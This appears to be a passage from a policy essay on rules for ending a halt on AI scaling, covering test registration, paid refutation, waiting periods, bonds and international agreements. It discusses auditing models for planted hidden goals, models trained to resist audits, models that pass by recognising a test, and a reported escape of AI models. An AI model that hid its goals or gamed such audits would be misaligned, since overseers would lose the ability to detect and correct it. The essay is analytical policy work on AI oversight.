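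The rule depends on how good an argument the judge requires. Westover also warns that safety cases will be complicated and hard to standardise, so regulators could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A simple, cautious test leaves less room for this. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note from a research group, gives an example. To rule out that a model could triple the speed of AI research, a company might set it ten research tasks. If the model completes fewer than five alone, the company can reasonably argue that the model won't speed research up that much. Otherwise, the company stops and investigates.

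### Restarting in small steps

A false pass does less damage if it permits only a little more scaling. Under a staged restart, a developer that met the criterion could train a model with, say, 50% more computing power than the last one. Unless the developer then renewed this permission with new evidence, it would expire and the halt would return automatically.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A drug company with an accelerated approval can gain from delaying its confirmatory trial, because it can keep selling the drug unless the FDA acts to stop it. If permission to scale expired automatically, a developer would want to finish the follow-up work quickly.

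Forethought says that if a model passes a test meant to trigger a pause but the company believes the model is harmless, the company should still pause, give a few employees access, and measure in a randomised trial how much the model speeds up their work. If the company then decides to proceed, it should review the decision every month for six months and prepare a new test that could trigger another pause. Forethought also suggests that a company pause, at least temporarily, if its software improves in 18 months by as much as it would have in three years at the pace of 2020 to 2023. This warning sign requires no judgement about alignment.

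Reaching ten times the original computing power in steps of 50% takes six steps, and a three-month review after each would add a year and a half. Companies would press for larger steps or faster reviews, and judges might start to renew permissions out of habit, as NASA's managers kept approving flights despite damaged seals. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of a step, since a better training method could make a model far more capable with no extra computing. Forethought would also let a company break its own speed limit to avoid falling behind a less careful competitor, an exception many companies would claim.

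### Waiting periods

A fixed waiting period is the only one of these rules that makes a developer's claims about its research irrelevant. The date is set in advance, so nobody can resume scaling sooner by declaring success early, choosing an easier test or funding friendly researchers.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes this as hopelessly short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day rule by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new model. The delay is still short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly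 worse.

Lifland expects a pause of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't independently confirm each other. Westover would prefer a six-month pause, or a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

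A company could get round a waiting period by releasing many small improvements, each just below the threshold that triggers it. But the main weakness is that the period gives researchers time to test a model without requiring them to, and ends whether or not anybody has learned anything. It works best as a minimum alongside a milestone, so that even a convincing result can't shorten the time others get to check it.

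A cap on computing power for research also has the advantage of not depending on safety claims. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. It roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of the total from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. Safety research would be exempt, so companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor would often find it hard to tell the two apart.

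### Bonds and liability

A bond is money that a developer deposits before restarting and loses if its safety claim proves false. In the earlier example, a developer pays $100 million to test a worthless method, with a 5% chance of a restart worth $20 billion. If a false pass had a 50% chance of being exposed, a $36 billion bond would reduce its average value from $20 billion to $2 billion, and the developer would only break even. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the bond would have to be $180 billion, which is more than Anthropic could pay from its cash and credit. Bonds therefore work much better when people are also paid to try to refute safety claims, because that makes exposure more likely.

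Ordinary liability is weaker than a bond in one respect, because a developer could lose a bond without anyone having to prove fault. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that standard, a developer that had passed an official test would have a good argument that it had been careful, even if passing didn't protect it automatically.

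A bond may be worthless if only the company's own promise backs it. Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine. Some states accepted just a promise to pay from the largest companies because they seemed financially strong, and three of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI company might ask for the same arrangement. A bond also gives a developer a strong reason to hide evidence of failure after it resumes scaling.

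### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it mainly prevents | Evidence | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Early declaration, narrowed tests | Heart trials before and after 2000 | Running the test privately first |
| Cap on attempts | Early declaration | Probability; drug regulators' files | Unreported runs |
| Secret or random tests | Narrowed tests | Economic theory | Leaks, or gambling on one subject |
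| Several tests with vetoes | Narrowed tests | Probability | One trick that beats them all |
| Paid refutation | Selective funding, early declaration | Cryptography | Restricting critics' access |
| Open research | All three, in part | METR's experience without it | Withholding awkward findings |
| Common fund | Selective funding, lenient judges | Gujarat experiment | Hopes of a job in the industry |
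| Burden of proof on developer | Early declaration | Drug approval | A judge who accepts weak arguments |
| Small steps that expire | Large harm from a false pass | Mostly reasoning | Routine renewal |
| Waiting period | Any gain from a false claim | Forecasts from one model | Many small improvements |
| Bond | Early declaration | Coal mining | A promise instead of a deposit |

Only the common fund has support from a randomised experiment, which tested it as part of a package of measures. Support for the other rules comes from theory, comparisons with other fields or common sense.

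Registration, a cap on attempts and unseen tests should be used together because each covers a weakness in another. Registration is nearly useless if the developer has already seen the test. An unseen test is much weaker if the developer can retry it without limit. A cap on attempts requires a registered method because otherwise nobody can say what counts as another attempt.

### A criterion rewritten

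In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Suppose a government had announced this criterion:

> Scaling may resume when auditors can reliably detect hidden goals planted in AI models.

A company could claim to have met it the next day. Nothing in the wording says how many models the auditors must examine, who plants the goals, how capable the models must be or what "reliably" means. A stronger version might have these clauses:

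| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The judge publishes the whole criterion, including the analysis, before the first official test and can't loosen it for that test. | Moving the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Outside teams, paid from a common fund, plant goals in 90 models by methods they keep secret until afterwards. Another 90 models have no planted goal. | Easy goals chosen by the developer, and auditors who succeed by accusing every model |
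| Auditors must correctly describe at least 88 of the 90 goals and accuse no more than nine of the other models. | Arguments about "reliably", and most lucky passes |
| The goals include deception in conversation and sabotage during long tasks, and some models have training in resisting audits. Auditors may miss no more than one goal of each kind. | A narrowed test, or good results on easy goals hiding failure on hard ones |
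| At least half of the models are as capable as any that exist. | Success only on weak models |
| Each auditing method gets two attempts a year, with new models and a $100 million fee each time. An unreported trial cancels a pass. | Retrying until luck helps |
| A second group of auditors repeats the test. For six months, anyone who can hide goals from the auditors in at least five of ten new models wins $20 million and blocks the restart. | Early declaration, and a field in which only supporters have money |
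| A pass permits training with up to 50% more computing power and expires after a year. | Relying on the result for much more capable models |

The third clause's pass mark of 88 out of 90 is meant to make false passes rare. If each model is an independent test, auditors whose true detection rate is 90% would find at least 88 of the 90 planted goals only about 0.5% of the time. Auditors who detect 98% would pass about 73% of the time, and those who detect 99% would pass about 94% of the time. A government that considered 90% detection good enough would choose a lower mark.

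The reward for critics requires five successes out of ten because even very good auditors will occasionally miss a goal. If a single miss could block a restart and auditors missed 2% of goals, 50 attempts would produce at least one miss 64% of the time. At that rate, the chance that auditors would miss five goals out of ten is below one in a million.

The rewritten criterion still tests only goals that people have planted. A hidden goal that developed during ordinary training might look different inside the model, and researchers can't collect 90 examples of such goals because they don't know which models have them. Extra clauses can't fix this, which is a good reason to keep the permitted step small. Developers would also need to remove any hidden goal the auditors found. If they did this by retraining the model until the auditors found nothing, they would be training it to pass the audit.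 To prevent this, the criterion would need another clause requiring developers to keep some of the auditors' methods out of training.

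## Can resumption criteria be too strict or too rigid?

Any rule that blocks ineffective safety methods will also block some effective ones. Under the rewritten criterion, for example, even auditors who detect 98% of planted goals would fail about a quarter of the time. Wrongly refusing to resume scaling delays its benefits, though some people would welcome the delay.

Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that while companies try to end a halt, others may spend money to keep it going after AI development has become safe. These could include companies or countries that want to catch up with a rival, and workers who fear for their jobs. The judges might also hesitate to end the halt because their salaries depend on it.

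Opponents of resumption could exploit a badly chosen condition. Finke points out that if scaling could resume only after a period without AI incidents, somebody could cause one. If the condition required a certain country to join a global AI project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

### What cautious drug approval costs

Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

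In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what this law had cost. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of drugs that didn't work. He estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

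People who defend a strict standard can be as partisan as a company that wants a lenient one. After Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's study in *Newsweek*, a senator held hearings at which FDA officials and their supporters attacked it. According to Reason, Peltzman heard about the hearings from a reporter and could respond only later. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for attempts to work out whether the FDA was too strict or too lenient.

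Still, the study had serious weaknesses. The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law. Economists later compared American companies with British ones and found that research had become less productive in both countries, though the decline was larger in the United States, so the law probably explains only part of the fall. Peltzman also judged drugs largely by how much people bought, which assumes that doctors and patients soon notice when a drug doesn't work. That assumption seems wrong, because by 1984 the FDA's review of drugs it had approved before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

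A better approach is to set the standard for each disease by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the loss from rejecting a good one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Trials usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the paper puts the best rate between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it puts the best rate between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual. The standard for resuming AI scaling should probably be closer to the one for prostate cancer, or stricter still, because a false pass could harm people who have little to gain from resuming.

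Keeping a strict standard need not cause a long delay if someone pays to save time elsewhere. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. In June of that year, the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October, over objections from the White House, it asked for about two months of safety data on at least half of the people in each trial. Companies still moved quickly because they overlapped the stages of their trials and began manufacturing before they had results, with governments paying much of the cost. Governments could similarly pay for several teams to check an AI milestone at the same time.

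### Who notices a wrongful refusal?

Friedman argued that regulators are bound to be too cautious. If an official approves a deadly drug, the victims can be identified and the deaths are front-page news, but people who die because an official refused a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

People harmed by a regulator's delays sometimes know what they are missing. AIDS patients knew what they were waiting for, and the FDA's review deadlines made every delay visible. A judge of AI milestones would hear much more about some losses from delay than others. The companies waiting to restart would complain loudly and could calculate the revenue they lost each month. Patients who might have benefited from a future AI model's medical discoveries could not even say which treatment they had missed, though their losses matter most.

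The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, tries to quantify those losses. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% annual risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic, that would destroy humanity's future. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the risk people face from those dangers during that year. The required reduction is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which dangers one counts.

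Suppose the risk from misaligned AI is 10% at the start of a halt, and research halves it every three years. In the first year the risk falls by about two percentage points, which easily justifies waiting. Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive today would restart without proof of safety after five years, when the remaining risk was about 3%. Even someone who counted only the survival of humanity would do so after 14 years, when it was about 0.4%.

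Carlsmith therefore thinks that campaigners who demand a formal proof, or nearly complete consensus, could go wrong by ignoring the downsides of waiting. This seems right, if incomplete. Carlsmith doesn't oppose restraint, and on these assumptions expects that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and generally finds that they should accept a delay of a few years at most.

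But nobody can measure the risk from misaligned AI to within a percentage point, so a judge who used this method would be choosing between experts' guesses. Companies would fund experts who guessed that the risk was no longer falling. Wrongly refusing to let scaling resume is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing it.

### Moving the bar

A regulator could also set a reasonable standard and raise it once someone was about to meet it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) gives two examples from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut down its oldest reactors for three months, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out. In the United States, building reactors remained legal, but regulators kept adding requirements, and nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

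The German case is not clear-cut. The government's technical advisers did find that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's against floods and power failures, though some had little protection against a plane crash. But Germany had first decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade before the accident, and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before it. The moratorium gave politicians a chance to return to the phase-out, which many voters already supported.

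Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors but did restart some of them. A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015, although polls showed that most people were opposed. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 33 usable reactors were running again. Lawsuits and local politicians delayed many of the restarts, but a written standard and a regulator willing to apply it were enough to restart an unpopular technology after its worst accident in decades.

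Tightening a criterion after it has been set can also discourage the research a halt is supposed to encourage. Economists who studied Soviet factories called this the ratchet effect. Managers who beat their production target got a higher one the next year, so they learned to hold back. Suppose a safety programme costs a developer $2 billion, and a restart is worth $20 billion. The developer will still pay for the programme if it sees at least a 10% chance that the judge will honour the criterion. If the programme costs $15 billion, the chance has to be at least 75%. The problem is therefore worst for the most difficult safety research, which probably matters most.

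A judge should sometimes tighten a criterion. If researchers found that a model had passed only because it recognised the test, for instance, that pass should not be enough for the developer to resume scaling. But the judge should have to point to evidence that nobody had when the criterion was set. Without such evidence, a rule that stops judges from loosening a criterion during a test should also stop them from tightening it, because otherwise they could only make it stricter.

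### Would anybody ever restart?

Some opponents of a halt think no criterion would be enough to end it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs. In it, antra argues that politics would make "anything like unpausing virtually impossible", that rational people can foresee this, and that somebody would therefore break the agreement, probably within three or four years.

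The first step is too strong. Governments and scientists have ended halts on Shuttle flights, recombinant DNA research and deepwater drilling, sometimes before meeting all their conditions. Barnett lists other halts that became lasting bans, including those on human cloning and atmospheric nuclear tests. The test ban is a poor example, though, because the moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. Few companies stood to make much money from human cloning, whereas AI developers would press much harder for a restart. Barnett put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%, which is far from certain.

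Barnett also expects governments to keep extending a halt because they fear the sudden jump in capability that stockpiled chips would allow. Suppose the stock of chips doubled every year for five years, reaching 32 times its original size. If each step of a restart increased the number of chips in use by 50%, it would take nine steps to use them all, so the jump doesn't have to be sudden. But the pressure to skip steps would increase with the number of idle chips.

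Next, antra argues that people would foresee a permanent halt. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the halt would break down within four years, since a company that believed the prediction would not expect to wait forever. Also, not everybody could be certain in advance that the halt would be permanent. A commenter on the conversation expected people to want to restart once they had good reason to trust AI systems, and companies that shared this expectation would have a reason to wait.

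The last step, from pessimism to cheating, is more convincing. Suppose a legal restart is worth $20 billion to a company, while training in secret is worth $4 billion, allowing for the chance of getting caught, and would rule out a legal restart. The company does better by cheating if it thinks the chance of a legal restart is below 20%. A believable way out of the halt would therefore help keep companies from cheating.

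However, a government that fears superintelligence may not want to cheat even if the halt is permanent. Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. If both race, each prefers to win. If neither races, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, but if one starts racing alone, the risk rises to 50%. A country that believed these figures might well prefer not to race, while one that thought the danger was imaginary would cheat whatever the resumption criterion was.

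People also disagree about whether a cheat could succeed. A commenter told antra that nobody can hide a data centre using several gigawatts of power. antra replied that research into more efficient methods needs far less power, and that a halt would make such research much more attractive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with 1% of the computing power of a leader that had stopped could catch up in about four and a half years. The rate would probably fall during a halt, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

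The planners behind Plan A are more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, they estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Part of the difference is that gaining a decisive advantage is harder than catching up with a leader who has stopped. Even if inspectors detected cheating, other countries might not be able to stop it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that countries could deter one another by threatening to destroy data centres. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to accept losing its own data centres to carry out the threat, and the United States might already have copied its models elsewhere.

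After the conversation, its writer was more wary of a halt but wanted to keep it as an option, with legislation drafted in advance. antra replied that political operators would take over any such plan at the decisive moment. That is a real danger, but they would have even more freedom if the plan were written during a crisis.

### Should a halt state its own way out?

Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that specifies what would have to be true for the whole agreement to end. Most instead specify how long the agreement lasts or how a country can withdraw. A country that thinks an agreement has served its purpose may have no better option than to leave, as the United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002.

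In an online debate with supporters of the MIRI agreement, supporters of Plan A objected that the agreement has no exit plan. A defender replied that it creates a body that can change the rules and could judge safety cases once people have credible ones to submit. Anything more detailed would be guesswork today, so it makes sense to leave the decision to people who will know more. Scher and colleagues similarly want an agreement that can last a long time because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they add that leaders could later decide on a shorter halt.

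A Plan A supporter answered that once this body starts approving AI development, the two plans are much the same. People can also already say something useful about which safety cases might work, such as those that rely on confining an AI system. The supporter's more serious objection was that the MIRI agreement would slow practical safety research, and so delay the evidence its judges would need. The defender thought researchers could ask the body for more computing power. That might work, but the body would then control whether researchers could produce the evidence for ending its own restrictions.

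Critics of a halt ask how we will know it is safe to resume, and another common reply is that the question applies equally to continuing. That is correct, so uncertainty alone can't settle who should bear the burden of proof. But developers also learn from smaller failures, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, so the reply goes too far in claiming that scaling teaches them only that they have not yet caused a disaster. It also doesn't help a judge who has to decide on a particular day whether the evidence is good enough.

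Finke grades several possible conditions by how accurately they would track the danger and how easily countries could verify them.

| Condition for relaxing a halt | Accuracy | Ease of verification | How somebody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date passes | Low | High | Developers prepare for the date and lobby against renewal |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of a restart cause incidents |
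| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required stays out |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Developers satisfy the wording without reducing the danger |

The grades are one person's judgement, and "high" seems generous for progress in safety, given how misleading safety tests can be. But the general pattern is plausible. Conditions that are easier to verify tend to be weaker evidence about whether the next model is safe. A judge with discretion can reject a result that meets the wording of a rule but not its purpose. That discretion also gives companies and campaigners more to gain by lobbying the judge, and makes it harder for outsiders to prove that the judge gave in.

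Carlsmith also points out that under an international agreement, judges could have broad discretion but too little information to use it well. Within one country, companies could submit safety cases to a neutral regulator that kept their secrets. An international regulator would have staff from rival countries, and the United States would probably assume that anything it disclosed about its methods would reach China. A precise test that inspectors can run without learning how a model was made would avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep some fixed rules even if a committee makes the final decision.

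### A fixed procedure with tests that can change

Finke recommends a compromise in the form of a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The countries would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large AI data centre.

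Finke's plan is vulnerable to deadlock. If the countries agreed on nothing, the agreement would apparently end, so a country that wanted to restart scaling could block every proposal and wait for the five years to run out. If the halt continued by default instead, a country that wanted to prolong it could also block every proposal. Continuing by default seems less dangerous while the burden of proof is on developers, but only if somebody outside the dispute can break a deadlock.

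The ozone agreements are a useful precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation without binding limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on certain chemicals and a procedure for revising them, with regular reports from scientific and technical panels. Countries can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, without negotiating a new treaty, and they have done so several times. An AI agreement could similarly fix who proposes tests, who votes and who bears the burden of proof, while letting a panel replace tests that stop working.

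Choosing the members of such a panel is harder. Some of the ozone panels' experts came from industry, which mattered less once chemical companies could profit from substitutes. In AI, even experts with no ties to a developer may depend on safety grants or have taken a public position on a halt, so it may be impossible to find a panel with no stake in the outcome. A government could instead choose members by lot from a list of qualified people, exclude anyone with a current financial interest, and have a separate group of ordinary citizens question the panel.

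The panel would also need some protection from politics. antra believes that committees have done good work only on uncontentious subjects or out of public view. A commenter pointed to the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution in secret. Meeting in secret might help panel members change their minds, but it would also hide lobbying, so the panel should at least publish its reasons and its contacts with companies and campaigners.

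Whenever the panel refuses a restart, it should have to state what further evidence would change its decision and estimate the losses from another year's delay. A developer could then start work on the missing evidence, and the public could see whether the panel asked for something different next time.
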